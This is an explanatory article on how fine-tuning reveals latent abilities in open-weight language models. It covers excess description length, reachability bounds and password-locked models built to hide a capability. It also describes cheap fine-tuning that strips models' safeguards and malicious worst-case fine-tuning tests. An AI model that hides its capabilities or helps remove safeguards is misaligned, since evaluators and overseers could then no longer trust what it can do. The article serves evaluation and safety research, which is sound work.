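# Measuring latent capabilities in open-weight models by third-party fine-tuning

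## What is being measured when a released model is fine-tuned

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. What it can do depends on a long list of numbers called weights, which set the strength of the connections in the program's network. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Some developers keep the weights private and let people use the model only through a website or a programming interface. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 among its examples. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on far less data than its developer used. Anyone who has the weights can do it, and some developers of private models sell fine-tuning as a service.

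This makes the scores a developer publishes at release hard to interpret, because people may use a different model from the one the developer tested. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two saved versions of OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same further training, one solved 8.5% in its best run and the other solved 55% in its best run. Best runs overstate what a single attempt would achieve, but the starting scores gave no sign of any difference. A latent capability is an ability that a model does not show by default but that a little prompting or training brings out. Elicitation means bringing out such an ability, as opposed to teaching the model something new.

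### From pretraining to release

Developers build a model in stages. They first pretrain it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, which gives it most of its knowledge but leaves it poor at following instructions. A model is called pretrained-only at this stage, before any instruction, safety or reward training. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Developers create a checkpoint every time they save the weights, and the checkpoint they finally publish is one of many.

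The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 is a useful example because the institute published every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that the version with 32 billion weights was first trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on another 100 billion with an emphasis on long documents. In post-training, the model learned to imitate good answers, then to favour the better of two answers (preference tuning), and was then trained with rewards. The stages up to the long documents took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which anyone who starts from the published weights does not have to repeat. Post-training took about 9 days. Renting the processors for all the stages would cost about $2.75 million.

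The boundary between pretraining and post-training is not always clear. Olmo 3's developers deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the middle of its pretraining, so the checkpoint they released as pretrained had already been trained on some of what post-training usually supplies. Several models also descend from that checkpoint, including one that reasons at length before answering, one that answers directly, and one that went straight from pretraining to training with rewards. Saying that "Olmo 3" gained ten points from fine-tuning therefore means little without naming the base checkpoint, the exact saved version from which the run started. Outsiders cannot always choose this checkpoint. The Chinese company Alibaba has not published a pretrained-only version of Qwen 3 32B, a comparable open-weight model, so any outside experiment on it has to start after Alibaba's own post-training.

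### Demonstrations, tool trajectories and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning can train a model on demonstrations or on tool trajectories. Suppose a trainer wants a model to fix bugs, such as a function that averages a list of numbers and crashes when the list is empty. A demonstration pairs the bug report with the corrected code, and training on it makes the model more likely to write that correction when given the report. A tool trajectory also records how a programmer or another model reached the correction, by opening the file, running the tests, reading the error message, changing a line and running the tests again. A model that imitates these trajectories learns where to look and when to check its work, which matters more in larger programs.

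Reinforcement learning needs no worked answer. The model attempts the repair several times, a program runs the tests on each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to do what it did in the successful attempts. Mao and colleagues explain that graders for mathematics work the same way, except that they check a final answer instead of running code. If every attempt fails, there is no success to reinforce, and the trainer learns nothing about whether the model had the ability.

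This difference affects what a result can show. A demonstration contains the correction, so it may teach the model something it did not know, whereas a passed test only shows that an attempt the model produced itself worked.

### Why the score goes up

Suppose a model repairs 20 of 100 bugs as released and 60 after fine-tuning. The extra 40 repairs can come from four different sources.

A released model may score poorly on a test because it refuses to answer. For example, a model trained to be cautious about computer security may refuse to fix a bug in a login page. Training it to comply, known as refusal removal, raises its score without making it a better programmer. Refusal removal changes a model's willingness to answer, but not necessarily its ability. Refusals can account for an entire score. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight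 LLMs* that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on one biology test because it would not answer.

Fine-tuning may also raise a model's score by teaching it to put answers it could already produce into the format an automatic grader expects. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, measured this effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model they trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning. They graded every answer both strictly, requiring the right number inside a set wrapper, and leniently, accepting the right number in any form. In one word problem, the untrained model reached the correct answer, 7, but got no credit under strict grading because it left off the wrapper. A short training run raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% and the share of answers with a valid wrapper from 9% to 53%. Lenient accuracy rose only from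 27.5% to 30.8%, a change well within the margin of error. Someone who saw only the strict score would therefore have greatly overestimated how much the model's mathematics had improved.

The third source is an ability that the model already had but used unreliably. Du and colleagues took 29 grade-school problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before training and right afterwards, and gave the untrained model 64 tries at each. The usual measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it was 0.235 for one try, 0.78 for eight and 1.00 for 64. So the untrained model could already solve all 29 problems some of the time, and training made it solve them reliably. However, the successes may include lucky guesses, since the model had 64 tries at problems with short numerical answers, and models this small may not behave like large ones.

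*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six open-weight models on whether statements, some containing a negation, were true. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal states could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model. Several pretrained-only versions did not use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected that. This fits an influential view that post-training adds little knowledge and mostly teaches format and style. But post-training does not always help. When the models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made their answers worse on average, although the classifiers could still separate the two. A released model can therefore perform worse than its pretrained-only version would have allowed.

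The remaining possibility is that fine-tuning teaches the model something new. If the bugs are in a company's private library that no public document describes, the model cannot have known the library's functions beforehand, so demonstrations that use them will teach it. Most cases are less clear. When Du and colleagues trained their model for 2,000 more steps, accuracy under lenient grading rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they call a modest genuine gain in reasoning. Lenient grading rules out the wrapper as the explanation, but the model may already have been able to solve those problems occasionally. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes distinguishing elicitation from teaching by how much information the training has to supply, with elicitation needing little and teaching needing a lot.

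A score can also rise because of how it is measured. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists three ways this happens: the trained model gets a larger test-time budget than the baseline, it gives confident answers where it used to abstain, or the test questions were in its training data. Several widely cited gains shrank substantially or vanished under a fair comparison, although the paper accepts that training with verifiable rewards works.

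### Exhibiting and possessing a capability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it does so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. In the paper's example of translating single words from French to English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because success would then only show that the model can look things up.

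Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden from a developer or auditor if some prompt would bring it out but that party does not know which one. To test how well fine-tuning recovers such capabilities, they deliberately hid some behind a password. Their definition also makes it very hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, since an untried prompt might always bring it out.

Even so, as its authors acknowledge, the definition covers only what a user limited to prompting might exploit. It omits capabilities that fine-tuning would easily elicit, which people with the weights or a fine-tuning service could therefore use. A prompt changes only the input, while fine-tuning changes the weights, and nothing guarantees that every small change to the weights can be matched by a prompt with the same effect.

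In mathematics experiments by Du and colleagues, adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the untrained model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% that training achieved. On the harder MATH-500, worked examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%. By the prompt test, the model already possessed nearly all of the first improvement and about a third of the second. A better prompt might have revealed more. Some of the remainder may also be new learning, and the definition provides no way to measure how much.

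One could extend it by asking what a model does after a reasonable amount of training, but then the dictionary problem comes back. Fifty thousand word pairs in the training data could teach a model French vocabulary, while a single translated sentence could hardly do so. Somewhere between the two, training stops revealing an ability and starts providing one, and "reasonable" does not specify that point.

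### Who does the training

The capabilities that fine-tuning brings out depend on who does it. Developers have the most to work with, since they hold every checkpoint, know what went into the training data, own the training software, and can run tests while they can still decide against a release. OpenAI used this position to run a malicious fine-tuning test before it released gpt-oss. In such a test, an evaluator trains a model for maximum hazardous capability to estimate the worst case of a release. For OpenAI's test, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, data on the subject and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Access to weights matters so much to this attacker because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by Bengio and colleagues' estimate, and downloading one avoids that cost.

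Outside evaluators, such as university groups and government institutes, often have only what is released to the public, unless a developer grants them more. They may be skilled but lack good examples of the task, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may become an unreliable test without high-quality demonstrations. A weak result from such a group can reflect the model's limits or poor data, and further experiments are needed to tell which.

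Most ordinary customers fine-tune a model to do a particular job, such as drafting legal documents, writing medical notes or handling a minority language, rather than to find its limits. Some download the weights. Others use a fine-tuning service, where the developer keeps the weights, can inspect the training data and can withdraw the model. Both groups can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to, even by fine-tuning on harmless data (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

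An adversary who holds the weights faces none of the controls of a hosted service, because no provider monitors the use, any filter around the model is easy to switch off, and nobody can recall the copies. Most people lack the skill or the motive to retrain a model for harm, but they may not need the skill, since Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models already fine-tuned to disable safeguards. At the low end, the computing for a run that removes safeguards may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether the difficulty of getting suitable training data holds people back. How much this matters also depends on the marginal risk of a release, which is the risk it adds to what existing models and tools allow. Bengio and colleagues caution that a series of small increases can add up to a large one.

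### Why the released version gives only a lower bound

Testing a model with prompts can show that it does something, but not that it never will. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) observe in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour that testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. The bound is looser for open-weight models, because users can alter the model as well as the prompt.

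Mao and colleagues give this a precise form with what they call reachability. Let θ be the starting checkpoint, B the training budget, and J the score on some task. For each training procedure A that the evaluator allows, A(θ, B) is the model that comes out. Then

R(θ, B) = sup E[J(A(θ, B))]

where E averages over the randomness of training and sup picks the highest value over all the allowed procedures. If doing nothing counts as a procedure, R can never be lower than J(θ), the score of the released version. How much higher it is, J(θ) does not reveal. The two OLMo checkpoints at 3.5% are a case in point.

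The same reasoning applies to the fine-tuned score. An evaluator tries only a few of many possible procedures, on one budget, and somebody else may do better. Greenblatt and colleagues add that a fine-tuning test does not capture what a model gains from tools, from software that lets it act in several steps, or from very large training runs that teach it new things. Most developers of leading open-weight models do not report even one such test. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one exception, gpt-oss.

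The released score is a lower bound on a test result, not on harm. Bengio and colleagues find that test results before deployment often overstate how useful a system is in practice. A published score can easily underestimate what further training could reach on the same test and still overestimate what the model would accomplish outside it.

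## Theory: telling a latent capability from a newly taught one

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, by Elizabeth Donoway, Hailey Joren, Fabien Roger and Jan Leike, gives evaluators a way to calculate how much information training has to supply. Excess description length (EDL) is the number of bits that a model absorbs from its training examples and can use on new ones. A low EDL would suggest that an ability was latent. This matters for open-weight models because someone with a handful of examples could bring out a latent ability, whereas teaching a new one usually requires finding or making a large dataset.

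### Loss as the length of a message

When a model answers a question, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. Its loss on the question is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer, or label. The loss is 1 bit for a label with probability 1/2, 2 bits for probability 1/4, and about 0.2 bits for probability 0.87. In data compression, the loss is also the length of the shortest message that would convey the label to somebody with the same model and question.

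Donoway and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and identical training software. Both have the list of training questions, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants Bob to end up with the same trained model as hers. Rather than send him billions of weights, she sends the labels one at a time. Both copies first predict the next label, Alice sends just enough bits to identify the right one, and both copies then train on it, so they stay identical. As the predictions improve, the messages get shorter. Alice sends each label before the model has trained on it, so memorising a label cannot shorten the message needed to send it.

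Some of what Alice sends stays unpredictable even for the finished model, such as which of two equally good names a programmer gave a variable. The test loss, which is the finished model's average loss on new examples from the same source, measures this remainder. EDL subtracts it once for each of the n training examples:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on question xᵢ with label yᵢ, θᵢ₋₁ is the model just before it trains on that example, and θ* is the finished model. The trainer may make several more passes over the data, but only the first counts towards the sum, because Bob can repeat the later passes without any new message. EDL divided by n is the average loss on the first pass minus the final test loss.

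### Two invented cases

Suppose a trainer fine-tunes a model on four examples. During the first pass, the model's loss on the labels is 2.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits in turn, for a total of 3.0 bits. The finished model has a test loss of 0.2 bits per label, so its expected loss on four new labels is 0.8 bits, and EDL is 3.0 − 0.8 = 2.2 bits. Now suppose another model trains on a hundred examples, and its loss per label falls evenly from 2.0 bits to 0.2. The average is 1.1 bits, so the first-pass total is 110 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.2 = 20 bits leaves an EDL of about 90 bits.

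Both models start at 2.0 bits and finish at 0.2, so comparing them before and after training would not distinguish them. But the model with four examples improved almost as soon as it was shown the task. The first label accounts for 1.8 of its 2.2 bits, and one label is unlikely to have taught a whole skill, so this looks like elicitation. The other model improved only a little with each example, as one would expect if each taught it a small part of a skill it lacked.

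Total EDL can be misleading because longer answers or larger datasets can raise it, so Donoway and colleagues also track how EDL per example changes as the dataset grows. In the invented cases, we can use the number of bits needed to encode the next label as the test loss at any point. The quick model has then absorbed 1.5 bits after one example and 0.55 bits per example after four. If it continued to a hundred examples, with each further label taking 0.2 bits to encode, its EDL per example would drop to 0.02. The slow model has absorbed only 0.1 bits per example after ten examples, but 0.9 after a hundred. EDL per example therefore falls from the start in elicitation but can rise at first in teaching.

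### When EDL can be negative

Training should not, on average, destroy useful information, so EDL, which measures what a model has absorbed, should not normally be negative. Donoway and colleagues prove that its expected value is at least zero if the training and test examples are drawn independently from the same source and the training algorithm is population-monotonic. An algorithm is population-monotonic if each update, on average, does not increase the model's loss on the whole source.

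The proof is short. The model has not yet trained on an example when it predicts the label, so the label's expected cost equals the model's average loss on the whole source at that moment, L(θᵢ₋₁). Adding up the examples gives

E[EDL] = Σ E[L(θᵢ₋₁) − L(θ*)]

and under the condition the finished model is, on average, at least as good as every earlier version, so no term is negative.

The result depends almost entirely on this condition, which ordinary fine-tuning can break. Large updates can make the loss fluctuate, and too many passes over a small dataset can make a model memorise it and get worse at everything else. If the trainer in the four-example case had continued until the test loss rose to 1.0, EDL would have been 3.0 − 4.0 = −1.0 bits, because the finished model would have been worse than it was, on average, during the first pass. Stopping before the loss on held-out examples starts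 to rise usually prevents this. EDL can also be slightly negative in a single run by chance, because the test set is finite.

### Simplified learners

Donoway and colleagues use several toy models to show what EDL does and does not count. Suppose someone labels 100 sentences "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin. Each label takes 1 bit to encode, because no toss helps predict another, and each new label still takes 1 bit with the finished model. EDL is 100 − 100 = 0, even if the model has memorised the whole list. Experimenters can therefore check their measurement by shuffling the labels of a real dataset. If EDL stays well above zero, something is wrong with the measurement.

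A single example can still make a large difference. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reasonably answer "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one demonstration shows which kind of answer the trainer wants. If eight rules are equally plausible and each predicts a different label, one example reduces the uncertainty about the rule from log₂ 8 = 3 bits to zero. That label takes 3 bits to encode, but knowing the rule can shorten the encoding of every later label by up to 3 bits. Elicitation can therefore succeed with very little data, provided that the model already assigned most of its probability to a few rules that include the right one.

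Donoway and colleagues add that EDL counts the bits needed to encode the label, log k for k equally likely labels, and not the drop in uncertainty about the rule, log m for m rules. But their formal version assumes that only one rule fits the example and that the possible labels divide the rules evenly, and both can be true only when k equals m. For example, a yes-or-no label that splits eight rules evenly takes 1 bit to encode, and four rules still fit.

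Rare inputs contribute little to EDL. A rule that saves 5 bits on 1% of questions lowers the average test loss by only 0.05 bits. EDL can therefore be low on a broad test even when the gain on a narrow task is large. An evaluator worried about one specialised ability has to train and test on it separately.

The early rise in teaching comes from tasks with many separate parts. Suppose a company's private software library has K functions, each demonstration uses one of them at random, and the model knows a function once it has seen it. If knowing a function saves Δ bits, then after n demonstrations, with u = n/K,

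EDL/n ≈ Δ · [1 − (1 + u)e⁻ᵘ] / u

This quantity starts near zero, peaks at about 1.79 demonstrations per function, and then falls as more demonstrations repeat what the model already knows. With 100 functions, the peak comes at about 179 demonstrations, when the model has seen about 83 of the functions. Seeing all 100 would take about 519 demonstrations on average. An evaluator who only ran experiments with thousands of demonstrations would miss the rise and could mistake teaching for elicitation, so the test needs small datasets as well as large ones.

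Format can cause the same mistake. A model that has to write "The answer is 12" learns the first three words within a few examples, which lowers its loss on every later one. EDL per example can then start high and fall, as in elicitation, before the model has learned any arithmetic. It can rise again when the arithmetic improves. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself, or establishing the format beforehand with instructions or examples in the prompt. Format can have a large effect. In the small model that Du and colleagues trained, the early gain came mostly from learning to add a wrapper.

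### Experiments with few bits and few parameters

Real networks are much messier than these learners, so the theory needs experimental support. Donoway and colleagues preview experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with Llama 3 models (1 to 8 billion weights), Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 14 billion) and TinyStories-1B. As predicted, EDL per token fell steadily in elicitation and rose at first in teaching. For the strongest evidence, they first taught models a skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, and then measured EDL on a task that needed it. The task then showed the elicitation pattern instead of the teaching pattern, and the amount of information it required fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. Without an experiment like this, classifying a task as elicitation or teaching would rely on guesses about what each model already knew.

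*Bits That Count*, presented at ICML in 2026, applies EDL to a wider range of tasks, including reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. Elicitation and teaching again had distinct patterns, and elicitation took orders of magnitude less information to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large share of its maximum performance.

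Another way to limit the information that training can add is to limit how many parameters (weights) it may change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the performance gap between pretrained-only and fully fine-tuned models. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. If the pretrained-only model scored 20 and the fully fine-tuned one 60, recovering 50% of the gap would mean a score of 40, and recovering 95% would mean 58. A logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered across several model families, sizes and kinds of task.

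At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 200 bytes, which leaves little room for a new skill. Choosing the parameters at random may not hurt performance much. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* found random selection competitive with LoRA at a similar number of trained parameters. LoRA, the most popular parameter-efficient fine-tuning method, leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter.

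However, a small change to a model can still take a lot of work to find, so the number of parameters changed doesn't measure how much work a third party would need. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model, and trained only 13 parameters. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the way to the 55.2% achieved by full training. This took about 200,000 graded attempts, with eight attempts at each of 8,523 hard problems in each of three passes.

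Morris and colleagues also found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well, and they suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, some of the latent ability may have been familiarity with the problems more than skill at solving them. The size of the gain is also unclear, because the paper gives two scores for the Qwen model on GSM8K word problems before fine-tuning, 76% and 88.2%. The 91% it reached with 13 trained parameters could therefore be a gain of 15 points or of about 3.

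The number of trained parameters also affects what an evaluator can find. Donoway and colleagues report that adapters fall behind full fine-tuning once EDL exceeds about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter in elicitation, and about 1 bit per trained parameter in teaching. *Bits That Count* uses such limits to predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning. An evaluator who saves money by using a small adapter could therefore underestimate what a better-funded trainer would achieve.

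It is unclear why the limit is so much lower in elicitation. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) found in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* that adapters trained to memorise random sequences could store 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter. That is at least twenty times the elicitation limit, so if their figure applies to the models in the EDL experiments, the adapters in those experiments had not run out of space. Donoway and colleagues list the theoretical basis of the limits as an open question.

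### Measuring a task by its shortest program

A low EDL does not prove that the model already had the ability. The task may just be easy to teach, like answering "yes" to every question. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition that takes this into account. They define the complexity of a task T at score δ, written C(T_δ), as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches that score. C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that does so with access to a model's weights θ. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

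I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

A program that always answers "yes" is tiny whether or not it can call a model, so the difference in length is close to zero. A program that solves school mathematics problems would presumably be very long without a model, but might be short if it could call one.

No procedure can compute these lengths in general, and C(T_δ) is especially hard to estimate because doing so requires solving the task without any pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore concentrate on C(T_δ | θ). They write programs that contain a compressed prompt, compressed training data or an adapter, and the length of the shortest one that reaches the target score is an upper bound on C(T_δ | θ). They started with three models, using checkpoints from the end of the first pretraining stage that scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. For the largest, the 32-billion-weight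 version of Olmo 3, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised accuracy to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took about 150 kilobytes, nearly 300 times as much. Accuracy for SmolLM3, a smaller model, levelled off only when the program reached about 6 gigabytes.

Whether school mathematics was latent in these checkpoints therefore depends on the target score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cutoff, so they report the whole curve of program length against score.

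After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly raised the scores further. That would fit the view that post-training makes existing knowledge easier to reach, but the developers of both model families had included GSM8K's training problems in their post-training data, so some of the apparent ease of access may come from direct teaching. The program length also doesn't include the data and computing used to find the program, just as the count of 13 parameters doesn't include the 200,000 attempts.

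### Dependence on the algorithm and the labels

EDL depends on the training procedure. Suppose the model in the four-example case learns more slowly, so that the labels take 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7 bits to encode on the first pass, and later passes over the same examples bring the test loss down to the same 0.2. EDL is now 7.4 − 0.8 = 6.6 bits, three times the earlier figure, although the starting model, the data and the final loss are unchanged. Donoway and colleagues regard this as a real difference in how efficiently the two procedures learn, and advise keeping the algorithm fixed in comparisons. To judge a release, though, an evaluator would need the smallest EDL with which any sensible procedure can reach a given loss, and trying a few procedures gives only an upper bound on it.

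EDL also requires correct answers from a single source, some for training and some for testing. There are plenty for school mathematics, but there may be hardly any for tasks that few experts can do. If the demonstrations are poor, EDL measures how quickly the model learns to imitate poor work. Even good demonstrations can inflate EDL. If a model can already repair a bug, but in a different style from the demonstrator's, its loss will be high until it learns the style, and EDL will include the bits from learning it.

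### Rewards and long tool use

Reinforcement learning has no labels whose information can be counted before the model trains on them. Donoway and colleagues confine their analysis to supervised fine-tuning and say that rewards need further theory. Morris and colleagues count the information in the rewards instead. If a grader only passes or fails each answer, k attempts at a problem provide at most k · H(R) bits, where H(R) is the uncertainty about whether an attempt will pass. Four attempts provide up to 4 bits if each has an even chance of passing, about 1.9 if each has a 90% chance, and none if all are certain to fail.

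They argue that almost all of this small signal is useful, whereas a model that imitates demonstrations also has to learn their irrelevant details. In their GSM8K experiments, training 13 parameters gave 91% accuracy with rewards but only 83% with demonstrations.

Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on three-digit addition with demonstrations and with rewards, and accuracy ended at about 94 to 96% either way. The demonstrations left about 193 bits of information specific to the 2,000 training examples, and the rewards left about 57. This information helps with the training examples but not with new ones, so it doesn't count as EDL. The results still show why counting rewards can be misleading. When a model often produces the right answer by itself, rewarding it reinforces the entire answer, which can contain far more than one bit.

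The outcome was different for answers the model rarely produced. Tan and colleagues planted random two-digit codes in the training data, and the adapter stored 92% of the codes' information when trained on demonstrations and none when trained on rewards. Even for codes that appeared 64 times, the model produced the right one in at most 10 of 1,536 attempts. The experiment covers only one small model and two artificial tasks, but it suggests that rewards mainly strengthen what a model can already produce. Measuring pass@k before training is another way to test what the model can already produce.

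Long tool-use tasks cause further difficulties, even with demonstrations. A trajectory includes replies from the tools, which the model does not need to learn to predict, so the evaluator has to decide which parts to count. The theorem also assumes that training and test examples come from the same source. When a model acts by itself, its earlier actions determine what it sees next, and one mistake can put it in a situation that no recorded trajectory covers. A low test loss on recorded trajectories does not show that the model could recover from such a mistake.

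A small change in loss can also accompany a large change in success rate. Suppose a task takes 50 actions, each with one correct choice, and training raises the probability of the correct choice from 90% to 99%. The loss falls by 0.14 bits per action, or about 7 bits over the trajectory, but the chance of getting all 50 right rises from about 1 in 200 to about 3 in 5.

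## Controlled experiments: capabilities hidden on purpose

To test their theory, Donoway and colleagues first taught models a skill, so they knew beforehand what each model could do. Other researchers also hide the skill, by training a model to do a task well in one condition, such as when a password appears in the prompt, and badly in every other. They then fine-tune the model without the password and see how much of the good performance returns. Greenblatt and colleagues developed this test in 2024, mostly on models with about 7 billion weights, which are small by current standards. Later groups have repeated it on models up to ten times as large.

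### Why a planted ability gives a known right answer

Nobody knows for certain how much hidden ability an ordinary released model has, so a weak result may come from a poor method and a gain may come from new learning. Researchers also know of few natural cases of prompting missing an ability a model had, so Greenblatt and colleagues had to create some to study them systematically.

A planted ability has a known size, because the people who hid it can enter the password and measure it. They can then work out what share of the hidden performance fine-tuning brings back:

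gap recovered = (fine-tuned score − locked score) / (password score − locked score)

Suppose a locked model repairs 10 of 100 bugs without the password, 50 with it, and 46 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has then recovered 36 of the 40 points between the locked and unlocked scores, or 90%. If it had raised the score only to 20, the evaluator would know the fine-tuning method was at fault, because the model can repair 50. In slides about the work, Greenblatt and colleagues call the models a test-bed for capabilities that are definitely present.

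Fine-tuning can raise a model above its password score, recovering more than 100% of the gap, because it can teach the model something while unlocking the hidden ability. Hiding an ability can also damage it, so that the model does worse than the original even with the password, which makes the password score too low a target.

Training a model to hide an ability can also produce an uninformative test. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, point out that if the training destroyed the ability, a failure to recover it is not evidence about the method. Entering the password shows whether the ability is still there. They add that if a few rounds of ordinary prompting can restore the ability, a method's success is weak evidence that it would work on a model that hides the ability better.

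### Locking a model with a password

Greenblatt and colleagues needed good and bad answers to the same problems. For the good answers, they usually fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights to do the task as well as it could. They got the bad answers from a much weaker model, usually Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion weights. They fine-tuned the weak model too, because otherwise its answers often weren't real attempts at the problem.

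They then took a fresh copy of the larger model, as it was before its fine-tuning, and trained it on both kinds of answer:

D = {(x, weak answer)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer)}

Here x is a problem, and the password is a fixed sentence placed before and after it. Most of the prompts with weak answers contained a wrong password, so the copy had to learn to respond only to the right one. Without the password, the finished model performs roughly like Pythia-1B. The password doesn't help solve the problem, so the model still has the stronger ability in the sense that Greenblatt and colleagues define.

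They locked models on four realistic tasks:

- For code, they used 3,837 programming problems that GPT-4 could solve, and ran tests on each program the model wrote.
- For mathematics, they used the 12,500 problems of MATH, a set of competition questions that need several steps of reasoning.
- For code critique, GPT-4 put a mistake into each of 3,726 correct programs and explained it. The locked model had to explain what was wrong, and a critique counted as valid if another model's numerical representation of its meaning was close enough to GPT-4's explanation.
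- For multiple choice, they used 15,439 questions from MMLU, which covers subjects from law to physics. The good answers here were the correct options from the dataset, and the weak model was a 7-billion-weight Pythia.

The critique score is the least reliable of the four because Greenblatt and colleagues set the threshold for "close enough" by labelling only 50 critiques by hand. For every task, they used separate problems for locking, fine-tuning and the final test, so a model could not raise its score by remembering a test answer.

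### What demonstrations recovered

On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did not do much better than four. In code and mathematics, the fine-tuned models came close to their password scores. This is probably because the locked model already contained two ways of answering, and the demonstration only had to switch it from one to the other. The theory of excess description length predicts this pattern for elicitation, where one example can determine which of a few known rules to apply.

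Greenblatt and colleagues trained on the single demonstration repeatedly, trying 256, 512 and 1,024 passes, and reported the setting with the highest average test score. Selecting by test score makes the result look slightly better than an evaluator could expect on fresh problems. For someone who has to write demonstrations by hand, though, this matters much less than the difference between writing one and writing hundreds.

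Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written solution contains more information than an answer letter and is harder to memorise. The correct letter out of four equally likely options provides only 2 bits of information, and a model can guess it by luck. Every line of a worked solution to a mathematics problem shows that the trainer wants a serious attempt.

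Critiques improved quickly but stayed well below the password score. The strong model for this task had learned to imitate GPT-4's explanations and then gone through preference training, which made it better than imitation alone could. When Greenblatt and colleagues used the strong model's own critiques as demonstrations, the gap almost disappeared, so the original demonstrations had held the locked model back. An evaluator testing an ordinary model would have no password score to compare with and could easily mistake the lower score for the limit of the model's ability.

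Weak demonstrations caused a similar problem. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama-7B, an older and less capable model, outperformed Llama-7B but often remained far below their password scores, regardless of the number of examples. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's 2024 dangerous-capability tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. If the earlier version was much worse at the task, the fine-tuned model may have performed below its full ability.

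As a check, they also fine-tuned the locked models on answers from the weak model that the locked models already imitated. This should not have helped, but scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Some locks were evidently so fragile that almost any training weakened them. The effect was small compared with the gain from good demonstrations and strongest after four times as many passes, so it explains only a small part of the main result.

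### Unlocking one subject with another

Evaluators often have good demonstrations for only part of what they want to test. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore fine-tuned locked models on 512 examples from one area and tested them on others. Training on algebra was as effective as training on a mixture of areas at unlocking geometry and number theory. Training on easy problems also unlocked the ability to solve hard ones. When they locked one model on both programming and mathematics, training on demonstrations of one usually unlocked the other. Results on MMLU were more mixed and depended on which subject the examples came from.

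The result mostly held when each subject had its own password, so a lock shared by all the subjects does not seem to fully explain it. The separate locks worked less well, though, with higher scores without the password and lower scores with it. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the general idea of a right answer may be more prominent in a model than the idea of a right answer in biology, so training the model towards right answers in biology also moves it towards right answers in general.

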